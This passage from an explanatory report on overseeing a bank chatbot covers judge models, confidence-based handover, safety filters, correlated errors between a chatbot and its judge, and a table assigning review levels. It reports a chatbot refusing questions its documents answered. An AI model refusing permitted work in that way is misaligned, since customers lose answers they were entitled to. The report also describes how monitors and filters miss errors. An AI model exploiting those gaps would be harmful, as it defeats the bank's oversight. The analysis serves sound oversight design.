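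**3. A second model as judge.** This model checks whether the reply is acceptable, given the conversation and the bank's rules. It might detect a complaint, which neither earlier check looks for. When Huyut added a reviewer that used the same model as the chatbot, violations fell from 9.6 to 6.4 percent of cases, and the chatbot refused no more legitimate requests than before. The system also processed about 1.8 times as much input text, which adds cost.

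**4. Declining or handing over.** If the system's confidence is low, it can reply that it does not know or pass the customer to an employee. Software can estimate confidence from the probabilities the model gave its words, or by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. *Pinocchio* (2026) sorted a model's answers to financial questions into three levels of confidence. It labeled 30 percent of them reliable, and 4.7 percent of those were wrong. That error rate is too high for a bank to send the answers unchecked, and people would still have to check most of the other 70 percent.

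Confidence is a weak guide when a model makes the same mistake consistently. In Wang's tests on one set of questions, 15 to 23 percent of the answers that a model gave in all eight repeats were wrong, depending on the model. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a judge that searches the web when its confidence is low and passes the case to a person only if its confidence is still low after the search. For a question about one bank's fees, the bank's own records would be a better place to search.

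A chatbot can also decline too often, leaving customers without answers to questions it could have handled. Katerenchuk and colleagues varied the share of unanswerable questions in their model's training from 10 to 30 percent and got the best balance at 22 percent. Above 26 percent, the model refused too many questions that its documents did answer. Handing customers over also requires someone to be available. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a bank's system that asks questions to tell fraud, scams and disputes apart and then hands the customers over. Late at night, that helps a fraud victim only if an employee is on duty to stop the payment.

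### When most alarms are false

Because most answers are correct, even a good checker can raise far more false alarms than real ones. The detector in *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (2025) was tested on 200 financial answers, half of them wrong. It caught 93 percent of the errors, and 80.9 percent of the answers it flagged were wrong, so it also flagged about 22 percent of the correct ones. At the same rates, it would flag about 22,400 answers at the bank with 100,000 answers and 500 errors, but only 465 of the flagged answers would be wrong.

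A detector that is useless for blocking answers may still be good at choosing which ones people read. If the bank blocked everything the detector flagged, nearly 22,000 customers a day would lose a correct answer. Sending the flagged answers to reviewers instead would take about 186 hours of their time, and at an 80 percent catch rate, 128 errors would get through. That is close to the result of full review for less than a quarter of the work. A real bank would probably get worse results, because the test was small and used planted errors and an old model, GPT-3.5.

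### General safety filters and financial content

Companies often place a ready-made safety filter between a language model and its users. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Bloomberg, tested four such filters on financial content. Testers had tried to provoke bad answers from several financial question-answering systems, and reviewers judged 772 of the 7,340 answers unsafe for problems including financial misconduct, leaks of confidential information and improper investment advice.

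With their standard settings, the filters caught between 1 and 12 percent of the unsafe answers. When Gehrmann and colleagues added descriptions of the financial risks to the filters' instructions, the best filter caught 25 percent, but it also flagged 32.8 percent of ordinary business questions, up from none. The filters' makers had trained them mainly to find material such as violence and hate, and adding a few paragraphs of instructions was not enough to make them apply financial rules reliably. Almost all of them let through "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a stock-market fund. The study covered investment firms rather than consumer banking, so these rates may not apply to a chatbot that explains fees.

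A later paper, *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), derived 35 kinds of violation from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents and trained a small model to recognize them. Its F1 score combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are right, and a perfect score is 100. On chatbot answers the model scored 85.4, compared with 64.1 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.1 and 28.9 for Llama Guard 3, one of the filters in the Bloomberg study.

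Such a filter may not work as well under another bank's policies. On 100 forbidden questions based on policies it had not seen, the model scored 68.4, which means it caught 52. After further training on the policy documents, it caught 88. The test included no permitted questions, so it couldn't measure how many false alarms the extra training caused. All the rules were Chinese, and a US bank would have to repeat the work with its own.

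### Why two models can miss the same error

A second model that checks a chatbot's answers adds less protection than its accuracy suggests if it makes the same mistakes as the chatbot, because it will approve those wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

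Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that judged which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent. Suppose two judges are each wrong in 8 percent of cases. With independent errors, both would be wrong in 0.64 percent. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong in about 5 percent, so the second judge would catch fewer than half of the first one's mistakes.

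Adding more judges of the same kind provides little extra evidence. Hossain and colleagues calculated that ten smaller judges together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge and found that both made errors in the same places, so using one after the other helped little.

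Similar training is one likely reason, and in a bank the two models may also work from the same information. If the chatbot and its judge both receive last year's fee schedule, the judge will confirm the wrong fee. In Huyut's experiment, the reviewer did not improve results on the 14-day limit, probably because it miscounted the days the same way the chatbot did. A bank can make its checks more independent by calculating dates with a program and taking the fee from the system that charges it.

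### Which outputs get which review

The table shows how a bank could divide its reviewers' time among different outputs. It is based on the OCC's principle that control should rise with the consequences of failure, and also on whether the bank can reverse an error and how many outputs there are. The volumes are illustrative.

| Output | Volume | Consequence of an error | Can the bank reverse it? | Review |
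|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a company's accounts for a loan decision | 40 a day | A bad loan or an unjustified refusal | Rarely, once it has lent the money | Approval before use |
| Email offering a new card to 200,000 customers | One text | Misleads many people at once | No, once it is sent | Approval before use |
| Reply to a customer who has lost their job | 300 a day | A missed payment or expensive borrowing | Often not | Approval before use |
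| Refund of up to $50 that a chatbot pays | 2,000 a day | A small loss that can repeat quickly | Partly | Live monitoring |
| Explanation of an overdraft charge | 20,000 a day | A wrong fee or an overlooked complaint | Usually, with a refund | Automated checks and sampling |
| Link that helps an employee find a blank form | 5,000 a day | A wasted minute | Yes | None |

This plan would take about 63 hours on a day with a card campaign. Loan summaries take 13 hours at 20 minutes each, which gives the reviewer time to open the accounts. The email takes one hour, and the replies about job loss take 20 hours at four minutes each. Having one person watch the refunds around the clock takes 24 hours, and reading 300 overdraft explanations at a minute each takes five. If those explanations are clean, the bank will reach its 3,000 in ten days. Reading all 20,000 explanations would take 167 hours a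 day, even at 30 seconds each.

The refunds could cost the bank up to $100,000 a day, so software should pause them if the hourly total is far above normal, and the employee on duty can then investigate. This check will miss customers who were wrongly refused a refund, because refusals do not raise the total. The bank should therefore also review a sample of refusals.

The plan is weakest where software has to recognize that a customer has lost their job. If it recognizes 90 percent of the 300 messages, 30 customers a day will receive a reply nobody has approved. The bank can lower the threshold so that more doubtful messages go to an employee, but each false alarm will take four minutes of the employee's time. The bank should also move outputs between levels when the system changes. For example, after an update to the model that explains overdraft charges, an employee could monitor the conversations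 live for the first few days while the new sample builds up.
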